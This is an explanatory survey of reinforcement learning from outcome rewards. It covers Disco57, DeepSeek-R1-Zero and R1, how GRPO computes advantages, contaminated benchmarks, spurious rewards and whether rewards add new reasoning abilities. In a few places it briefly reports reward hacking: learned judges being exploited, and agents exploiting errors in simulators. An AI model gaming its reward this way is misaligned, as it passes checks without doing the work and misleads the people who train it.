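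Disco57, the rule discovered from 57 Atari games, outperformed the best human-designed algorithms on those games, including MuZero. It also worked well on several benchmarks that were not used to discover it. In NetHack, it would have placed third in the 2021 competition without the hand-designed subtasks or extra rewards that the leading entries used. A rule discovered from 103 more varied environments did even better on unfamiliar environments.

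This removes a human contribution that was present even in AlphaZero. It also gives some support to the idea that an outer learning process could find the innate knowledge that evolution gave to animals. However, only the learning rule carries over to a new game, not any skill at playing. Each new agent still starts with a blank network and needs a reward that it can reach. The researchers also chose the overall form of the rule and the games used to discover it. Kahn reports that Oh will now run reinforcement learning at Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, so this line of work may well continue there.

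No agent trained from scratch seems to have become competent across dissimilar domains in 2026. The published results are narrower, and some point to shortcomings of reward alone. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained one small network to take examples of a hidden rule, such as rotating and recolouring a pattern, and encode the rule for a second network in eight invented symbols. The first network's only feedback on its message was whether the second applied the rule correctly to a new pattern.

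The two networks developed a working code. When training began with single operations and added longer combinations later, they got 15.8% of new three-operation combinations exactly right. When all the tasks were mixed together from the start, they got only 2.3% right, because the first network tended to send the same message whatever it saw. The second network then learned to ignore the messages, after which no message could earn more reward than any other. Adding an incentive for informative messages fixed most of the problem without a special order of tasks.

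Capone's networks also needed more than reward to learn perception. When the first network had to learn from the reward how to interpret the patterns too, its accuracy on new combinations was only 1.7%. It did better when its visual part was trained separately to find structure in the examples. This is a small experiment with invented symbols, but it fits LeCun's view that perception should be learned mostly from prediction and similar signals.

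### Where could a rich enough world come from?

Results from XLand, AdA and Kinetix suggest that agents generalise more widely when their training tasks vary more. One could extrapolate to a world so rich that success there requires language, science and an understanding of other people. *Reward is enough* makes a similar argument, but results from games cannot establish that such a world can be built.

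Sutton and Javed's objection that experts must decide what goes into a simulator applies here. An agent in XLand can discover a new use for a ramp, but it can't discover chemistry, because XLand has none. Adding chemistry, economics and human conversation would require models of all three, accurate enough that an agent couldn't get its reward by exploiting their errors. A large enough population of agents might create some of this complexity for one another, as opponents do in self-play. But they would have little reason to invent anything resembling human language or law, and agents that developed their own culture might be of limited use to people.

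The real world is varied enough to train broadly capable agents, but practice there is slow. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. If each had taken an hour, playing them one after another would have taken about 5,000 years. A thousand robots working in parallel could make that many hour-long attempts at a single skill in about five years, if nothing broke and someone reset every attempt.

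Simulators learned from video could provide far more variety than hand-built worlds do. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets an agent move around in it for a few minutes. But Genie 3 learned from recordings, many of which people made, so agents trained in its worlds would still depend indirectly on human data. SIMA 2, the company's best-known agent for 3D worlds since XLand, also depends on human data because it builds on a pretrained language model, which the XLand agents did not.

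The lack of a suitable simulator mostly means that nobody has been able to test the from-scratch claim at the scale where general ability might appear. It isn't evidence that the claim is false. Researchers have at least measured how performance grows with computation in Craftax, a fast game in the style of Minecraft and NetHack. Formal mathematics is one of the few large subjects that a computer can simulate exactly, since a proof checker applies the same rules to every step. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's methods to it, but started from a pretrained language model.

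## Language models trained on whether the final answer is right

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is one of the best-documented tests of how much outcome rewards can add to a pretrained language model. Newer models are much stronger, but few developers have explained their training in as much detail. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models for publication in *Nature*, which is rare for an AI company. Later studies suggest that results like DeepSeek's depend heavily on what the base model learned before reinforcement learning.

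### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

At the time, developers usually trained a base model to imitate worked solutions, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before training it with rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, skipped this step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

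DeepSeek put every question into the same short template. The template described a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a problem and then answers it, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. It contained no worked examples or advice on how to reason.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program checked whether the final answer or the model's code was correct, and whether the reasoning was inside its tags. The format check makes this slightly more than an outcome reward, but it gives no hint about how to solve a problem. According to the paper's supplement, DeepSeek used about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic for this kind of training. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether an ordinary written proof is correct.

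R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. That is about 5.3 million attempts, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. The comparison is rough, since one attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens, but it gives some idea of how much starting from a pretrained model helps.

The main test was the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. Human competitors averaged about 38%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

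Responses also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Part of the increase came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

The model increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, but its use rose sharply after step 8,000. In one response, the model stops halfway through an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again. Word counts are a crude measure of reflection because the list includes "but" and "however", which would appear more often in any longer text.

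### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

R1-Zero learned with GRPO, which compares the reward for each attempt at a question with the average reward for its group of attempts. In the earlier example, 2 of 8 attempts were correct, so the average reward was 0.25. The algorithm then takes three more steps.

1. It computes the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.
2. It gives each attempt an advantage, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

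$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The correct attempts get (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

3. It adjusts the network to make the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

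ρ is the probability of an attempt under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a correct attempt has no further effect once it is 20% more probable than when it was generated. D_KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed changes to the policy but didn't keep it close to the base model.

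Rare successes have a large effect. If only 1 of the 8 attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If 4 are correct, each correct attempt gets +1 and each incorrect one gets −1.

GRPO's main advantage is that it takes less computation than PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard algorithm. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues argue that such predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. When they compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. So it seems that R1-Zero could also have been trained with PPO, but with more computation and tuning.

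The algorithm also has biases that make longer reasoning harder to interpret. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. The usual form of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each response, which favors long wrong answers over short ones. In the example above, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a penalty of 0.58/1,000 per token, while a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of that.

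Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and trained a small model with each version. Accuracy was about the same, but the model trained with the corrected version gave much shorter wrong answers. Some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses may therefore be a side effect of the algorithm. The formula in the *Nature* paper doesn't show the averaging over tokens, so it is hard to tell how much.

### What DeepSeek rejected, and what it added to make R1

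DeepSeek also tried process rewards and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned judge of steps leads to reward hacking, and retraining the judge to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek also avoided learned judges of final answers when training R1-Zero because it was concerned about reward hacking.

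A search in the style of AlphaZero didn't work well either. There are far more ways to continue a text than to continue a chess game, so DeepSeek had to limit the search, which then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network that could accurately judge half-finished answers, which DeepSeek found hard to train. R1-Zero therefore learned without the move-by-move targets that AlphaZero's search provided.

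R1-Zero was good at exams but awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built the finished model, R1, from the same base model in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero supplied correct solutions, people rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.
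2. Outcome rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions that had passed a check, and 200,000 covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks.
4. More reinforcement learning, which combined outcome rewards with learned models of helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

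The scores below are percentages, apart from the AlpacaEval figures, which are win rates against another model's answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
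| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics and slightly worse at graduate-level science. It improved much more at following instructions, editing code and answering open-ended requests, for which DeepSeek relied heavily on examples and learned preferences. Guo and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards could work for any task that a program can check reliably, and that tasks without such a check, such as writing, remain an open problem. In the supplement, they also warn against reading too much into R1's lifelike, first-person reasoning style, which mostly reflects DeepSeek's choice of examples.

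### How much the base model already knew

DeepSeek-V3-Base had already trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. According to the supplement, this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add text written by other models, but that some of the web pages in the training data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models.

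Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH problems and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". So outcome rewards made reflection much more common but didn't create it. It's also unclear whether reflection caused R1-Zero's success, because the model's responses with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate than those without it.

Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Liu and colleagues showed how easily the choice of prompt can inflate the results. Without any template, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests. With DeepSeek's template, it averaged 7.9%. Training with outcome rewards brought it to about 40% in either case. A researcher who started with the template could report a gain of 32 points, although 25 of them only repaired damage done by the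 prompt. (DeepSeek's own base model didn't have this problem, since the template made it more likely to answer questions.)

Other base models gained much less. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's same-sized Llama-3.2-3B identical training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check its results, backtrack from mistakes, set subgoals and work backwards from the target.

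Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small number of examples of these habits. When trained with the same rewards as before, it roughly matched Qwen. This worked even when the examples reached wrong answers, as long as they showed the right habits. Extra pretraining on text that contained many such habits had a similar effect. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from outcome rewards until they had trained it on more mathematical text.

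*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tracked similar behaviors across a wider range of open models. It used GPT-4o to look for backtracking, verification, subgoals and the systematic listing of cases, and found that longer responses didn't always come with more verification.

DeepSeek's early attempts with small models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not improve AIME scores. The responses grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large enough base model. But the supplement also reports a success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which its developer had specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the developer's own fine-tuned version. This suggests that relevant pretraining can partly make up for small size.

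Qwen2-Math-7B also came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so its training data can't have included o1's solutions. Its improvement is therefore good evidence that long reasoning can develop without a reasoning model to copy.

### Random rewards and leaked questions

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to give correct answers with training it on rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, by 29 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.

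Most of these gains disappeared in other model families, including Llama. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even when it has no way to run it, and its responses that contain code are more often correct. Training with random rewards raised the share of such responses from 65% to more than 90%. Without clipping, random rewards should strengthen each habit about as often as they weaken it, but the clipping in GRPO favours what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably.

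Leaked test questions are another possible explanation. Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

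These results are a strong reason to distrust any improvement shown only with Qwen2.5 on old mathematics tests. They are weaker evidence against outcome rewards in general, because correct rewards still worked on new problems.

Contamination could also have affected R1-Zero's headline result. The 2024 AIME took place months before the July 2024 cutoff for the base model's training data. DeepSeek removed pretraining texts that shared a sequence of ten words or tokens with the test questions, including about six million texts in mathematics, but it acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. Better evidence comes from two results that memorised answers can't explain. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which was held after the cutoff, and the reward-trained version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6% for the developer's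 fine-tuned version.

### When exact answers are too strict a test

Unlike most numerical answers, the answer to a factual question can be partly right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with partial credit helps a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters), answer questions that require several linked searches of Wikipedia.

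They compared three rewards and trained three models with each:

- Exact match gives 1 if the answer has the same words as a reference answer and 0 otherwise.
- Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model gives).
- Token-F1 with a floor also gives 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer that shares no words with the reference.

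If the reference is "President Barack Obama" and the model answers "Barack Obama", exact match gives 0. Precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so token-F1 gives 0.8. All three rewards depend only on the final response, not on the searches that led to it.

The best model answered 35.2% of questions exactly right across seven test sets, compared with 9.2% before training. In each of the three comparisons, rewarding only exact matches produced the worst model, even when the test also counted only exact matches. This is probably because a weak model often gets every attempt in a group wrong, which leaves GRPO with no signal under exact match, while partial credit can still score a near miss above a completely wrong answer. However, some of the training measurements that Jayadas and colleagues discuss don't fit this explanation.

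The result may not hold for larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with 3 billion or more parameters in which token-F1 did worse than exact match, because the model stopped giving final answers until the researchers added a penalty. Another study, with a 7-billion-parameter model, favoured token-F1. The experiment also doesn't test learning from a base model, because Qwen3.5-0.8B's developer had already given it further training. Before any reinforcement learning, rewriting the prompt raised the model's score about elevenfold, more than the rewards did afterwards.

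### Training without human questions or answers

R1-Zero needed no worked solutions during reinforcement learning, but it still needed tens of thousands of questions with known answers. Several projects have tried to do without these as well.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve programming puzzles. The solver had to predict a short program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. A Python interpreter checked whether each puzzle was valid and each solution correct. As a solver, the model received an ordinary outcome reward. As a setter, it received 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always failed, so a puzzle solved in 2 of 8 attempts earned the setter 0.75.

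This method raised the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code by about 10 points on programming and mathematics tests. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 3. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, but the claim of "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the reinforcement learning. The base model had already been trained on a huge amount of human code, and people had designed the programming language and chosen the three types of puzzle.

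R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published later that year, also did without the interpreter. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, and another answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with the most common one, the reward for the question is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when half of them agree. Qwen3-4B improved by about 6 points on mathematics tests, but as the questions got harder, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. Because the reward measures agreement rather than success, it isn't a true outcome reward, and training can't correct a model that is consistently wrong. The method also depends even more on what the model learned from human text, because nothing outside the model checks the answers.

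Games can provide such an outside check. In SPIRAL (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by having it play simple two-player games against itself, including noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker. The reward was the result of the game, as in AlphaZero, and the model needed no game records or expert moves. The remaining human input was the rules of the games and the pretraining, which had taught the model to read and reason about those rules in words. The training also made the model somewhat better at mathematics.

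Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has the most reliable check because it writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify them. It uses an AlphaZero-style search in which the model suggests next steps and estimates how close the proof is to completion, while Lean carries out each step. The model trains on the successful proofs.

DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a human-written library of formal mathematics. Another language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did little harm, because the result was usually still a problem that Lean could check. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on those too.

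In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, though people had to translate the problems into Lean first and it needed up to three days for a problem. It relied on text, proofs and problems written by people, but its reward didn't depend on human judgement. It could therefore keep learning from problems that nobody had solved in Lean, as long as it sometimes found a proof.

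### Rewards during pretraining

All of these systems depend on pretraining, which raises the questions of how much they need and whether training on rewards can replace some of it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Qingxiu Dong and colleagues at Microsoft turned ordinary text into a source of verifiable rewards. The model reads the beginning of a passage, reasons about how it might continue, and earns a reward of 1 if it correctly predicts the next token. For example, doing the arithmetic would help it predict what follows "1,683 + 950 − 315 =".

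This could make almost any text usable for reinforcement learning without separate questions and answers. But reasoning before every token takes a lot of compute, so Dong and colleagues selected the harder tokens from a few thousand competition problems and their solutions. They started with a model that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. The method therefore still used human text, both to prepare the model and to supply every correct answer.

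RLP, a related method from Nvidia, rewards a piece of reasoning by how much it improves the prediction of the next token:

$$r = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far, reasoning}) - \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

If reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 20% to 50%, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The model therefore gets useful feedback even when its best guess is wrong. Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues reported that RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on mathematics and science tests by about 19%. RLP works on an ordinary base model and doesn't need an answer checker, but it still relies on human text for pretraining and as the standard of success. It is arguably closer to Yann LeCun's idea of learning by prediction than to learning from wins and losses.

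In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining a model can start to learn from outcome rewards. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained those copies with GRPO on mathematics problems.

Outcome rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to 18% in a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. That is roughly the text of 30,000 long books, and about 1/3,700 of what DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on. With 10 billion tokens of pretraining, outcome rewards alone worked about as well as first fine-tuning the model on one worked solution per problem and then applying the rewards. Rewards alone also increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

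Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve when the researchers changed only the random seed, and the 18% figure comes from runs that succeeded. Rewards also helped less on the harder MATH problems. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with four times as many parameters started out better but gained no more from the rewards. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the original model's pretraining led to much larger gains.

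These results suggest that reinforcement learning needs less from pretraining than DeepSeek's failures with small models had implied, but they come nowhere near showing that it can do without pretraining. About 20% of the original pretraining text was high-quality mathematics, far more than in a typical web collection, and the reinforcement learning still used existing problems with known answers. The copies that solved more problems before reinforcement learning generally solved more afterwards, as the theory of coverage predicts.

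In experiments with three small language models on artificial tasks, Qu found in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) that a model could perform every individual operation reliably and still fail to learn how to combine them, because it never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples of combined operations led to some initial successes, after which outcome rewards produced large gains.

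### Language agents without general pretraining

A language agent can avoid general pretraining by copying a model that has already had it. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained language agents with 5 to 50 million parameters from random initialisation. They trained a separate agent for each of three environments: Crafter, a simple survival game similar to Minecraft; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and a set of household tasks in which the agent has to ask about missing instructions.

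Each agent began by imitating successful attempts by a much larger language model, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The largest sets of demonstrations contained about 85,000 decisions for Crafter, 43,000 for WebShop and 63,000 for the household tasks. A 10-million-parameter agent completed 5% of the household tasks after training on the smallest set and 67% after training on the largest.

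The agents then trained on rewards from the environment. In Crafter, which has 22 possible achievements, a 5-million-parameter agent improved from fewer than 9 achievements per game to about 14, compared with its teacher's average of 12. Agents for the household tasks also surpassed their teacher on unseen tasks. In WebShop, the best run reached 67%, compared with the teacher's 70%. Training on rewards could therefore make a very small agent better than the model it had copied, at least in a narrow setting.

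The teachers sometimes kept helping after the demonstrations. In one version of the method, the agents periodically went back to studying their teacher's responses, because rewards for completing a task don't directly check the language an agent writes along the way. In the household tasks, another language model also answered the agents' questions. Models rather than people wrote the demonstrations, but those models had learned from human text, so the agents still depended on it indirectly.

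DeepSeek's results suggest that imitating another model's solutions can work better than outcome rewards for larger models too. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of training with outcome rewards. The same base model scored 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate solutions from R1.

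## Controlled tests of whether reward adds abilities or brings out existing ones

When training on outcome rewards makes a language model better at mathematics, the model may have learned to do something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Accuracy on a single attempt rises in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by letting the model attempt each problem many times, before and after training. They disagree about how to interpret the results.

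### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is about 99.9%. After training, it always solves one problem and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen fivefold to 50%, but pass@64 has fallen to 50% because extra attempts no longer help. An evaluation that used only pass@1 would miss that the model can no longer solve the second problem.

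In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, for example, this gives a pass@5 of about 78%.

A high pass@k suggests that a base model can already produce correct solutions and that training only has to make them more frequent, but pass@k also counts lucky guesses. These are much more likely on the AIME, which has only 1,000 possible answers, than on software tests. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times on an AIME problem would have a 64% chance of guessing the correct answer at least once.

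### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after training with outcome rewards. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, giving each model 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and problems with images, though most of those models had already been trained to follow instructions before the reward training.

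The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

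The gap also grew during training. These are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, which practised on 2,000 competition problems:

| GRPO steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

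To check whether the base model had guessed its answers, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, so lucky guesses explain little of the result. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k.

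They conclude that current methods make a model more efficient at finding answers it could already reach, and that the base model sets an upper limit. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small test with a consistent result. On 29 grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

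### Objections to the upper limit

The experiments were fairly small. The training run in the table used about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, whose base model had nearly a hundred times as many parameters. The smaller run also reused the same 2,000 problems, with about 230 attempts at each. After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so some of the narrowing may come from training too long on too few problems.

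In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. Bansal and colleagues found that rewards alone raised pass@32 in early pretraining checkpoints, which also counts against a general rule that rewards only narrow what a model can do.

Some of the narrowing seems to be a side effect of the algorithm. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out that GRPO can reinforce only the correct solutions that appear in a group. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 2% of all its attempts use an unusual but correct method. About 84% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures but no example of that method. The update then favours the common methods, and the unusual one tends to lose probability. This does harm if another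 problem can be solved only with the unusual method. With groups of 64, the figure falls to about 27%, but training takes much more compute.

Plyusov and colleagues instead gave less weight to problems that the model already solves often. With eight sampled answers per problem during training, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on mathematics tests from 64.1% to 70.3% without lowering pass@1. So reweighting the same pass-or-fail results can preserve many of the rare solutions that ordinary GRPO loses.

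### A curriculum at the edge of what a model can do

Keeping old solutions is easier than finding new ones, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this in three rounds of training. In each round they did the following:

1. They let the model attempt every practice problem 256 times, to find the ones it solved rarely or never.
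2. They trained it to imitate 20 to 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by another model.
3. They applied GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary training with outcome rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these, but they no longer solved 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

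This is decent evidence that a model can exceed its initial abilities with very little help. But that help included worked solutions, which Cai and colleagues didn't test without the rewards, so the result isn't evidence about outcome rewards alone.

Some of the starting scores also look wrong. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. DeepSeek reports about 86% for the same model with one attempt. The test most likely cut off long answers. If so, some of the problems counted as unsolved were ones the models hadn't finished answering, and the training may partly have taught them to finish sooner.

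### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

A cleaner way to test for new abilities is to teach a model two skills and check whether rewards can teach it to combine them. Lifan Yuan and colleagues did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They trained models on individual functions and withheld every example that applied one function to the result of another. According to Qu, reinforcement learning then taught the models the missing combinations, and the ability carried over to new settings.

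Other researchers have had less success. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, chose a task that their base model, Qwen3-8B, couldn't do at all. The model sees three examples of a grid of coloured cells before and after a change, and has to write a program that makes the change, using a language with 119 basic operations. The researchers first trained the model on 450 examples of single operations. It then failed all 500 two-operation tasks, with 512 attempts at each. After training with GRPO, its pass@64 was still 1% or less.

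Adding 100 two-operation examples to the teaching raised pass@64 to about 18%. GRPO then added about 2 points at k = 64 and no detectable gain at k = 512. The examples had to require two operations. Flipping a grid top to bottom and then left to right is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, and examples with single-operation shortcuts like this taught the model almost nothing about combining operations.

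The results of *Select and Improve* (2026) fall between adding abilities and bringing out existing ones. After seeing two-part examples, a model learned from rewards to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples it didn't improve, even though it had the individual skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately through rewards mostly failed on problems that needed both.

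Training directly on combined problems works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part mathematics problems to training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could also solve larger puzzles and use arrangements of operations that hadn't appeared in training.

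Ma and Anand suggest that pretraining explains why Yuan and colleagues got a better result. A model trained on a large part of the internet has processed many examples of applying one operation after another, so rewards may only have brought out an existing tendency to combine operations. This is very hard to rule out with an ordinary pretrained model.

### A model whose pretraining is fully known

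Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this uncertainty by inventing a miniature language and pretraining a small model on nothing else. The language has 20 letters and a fixed list of rules. Each rule lets a letter expand into a particular string, or lets that string contract back into the letter. In their example, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. The string ndiq therefore contracts to a in three steps:

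ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The pretraining data consisted of random chains of these steps, with expansions and contractions mixed together, rather than solutions to problems. Each step applied only one rule, so the researchers could be certain that the model had never seen a step that combined several.

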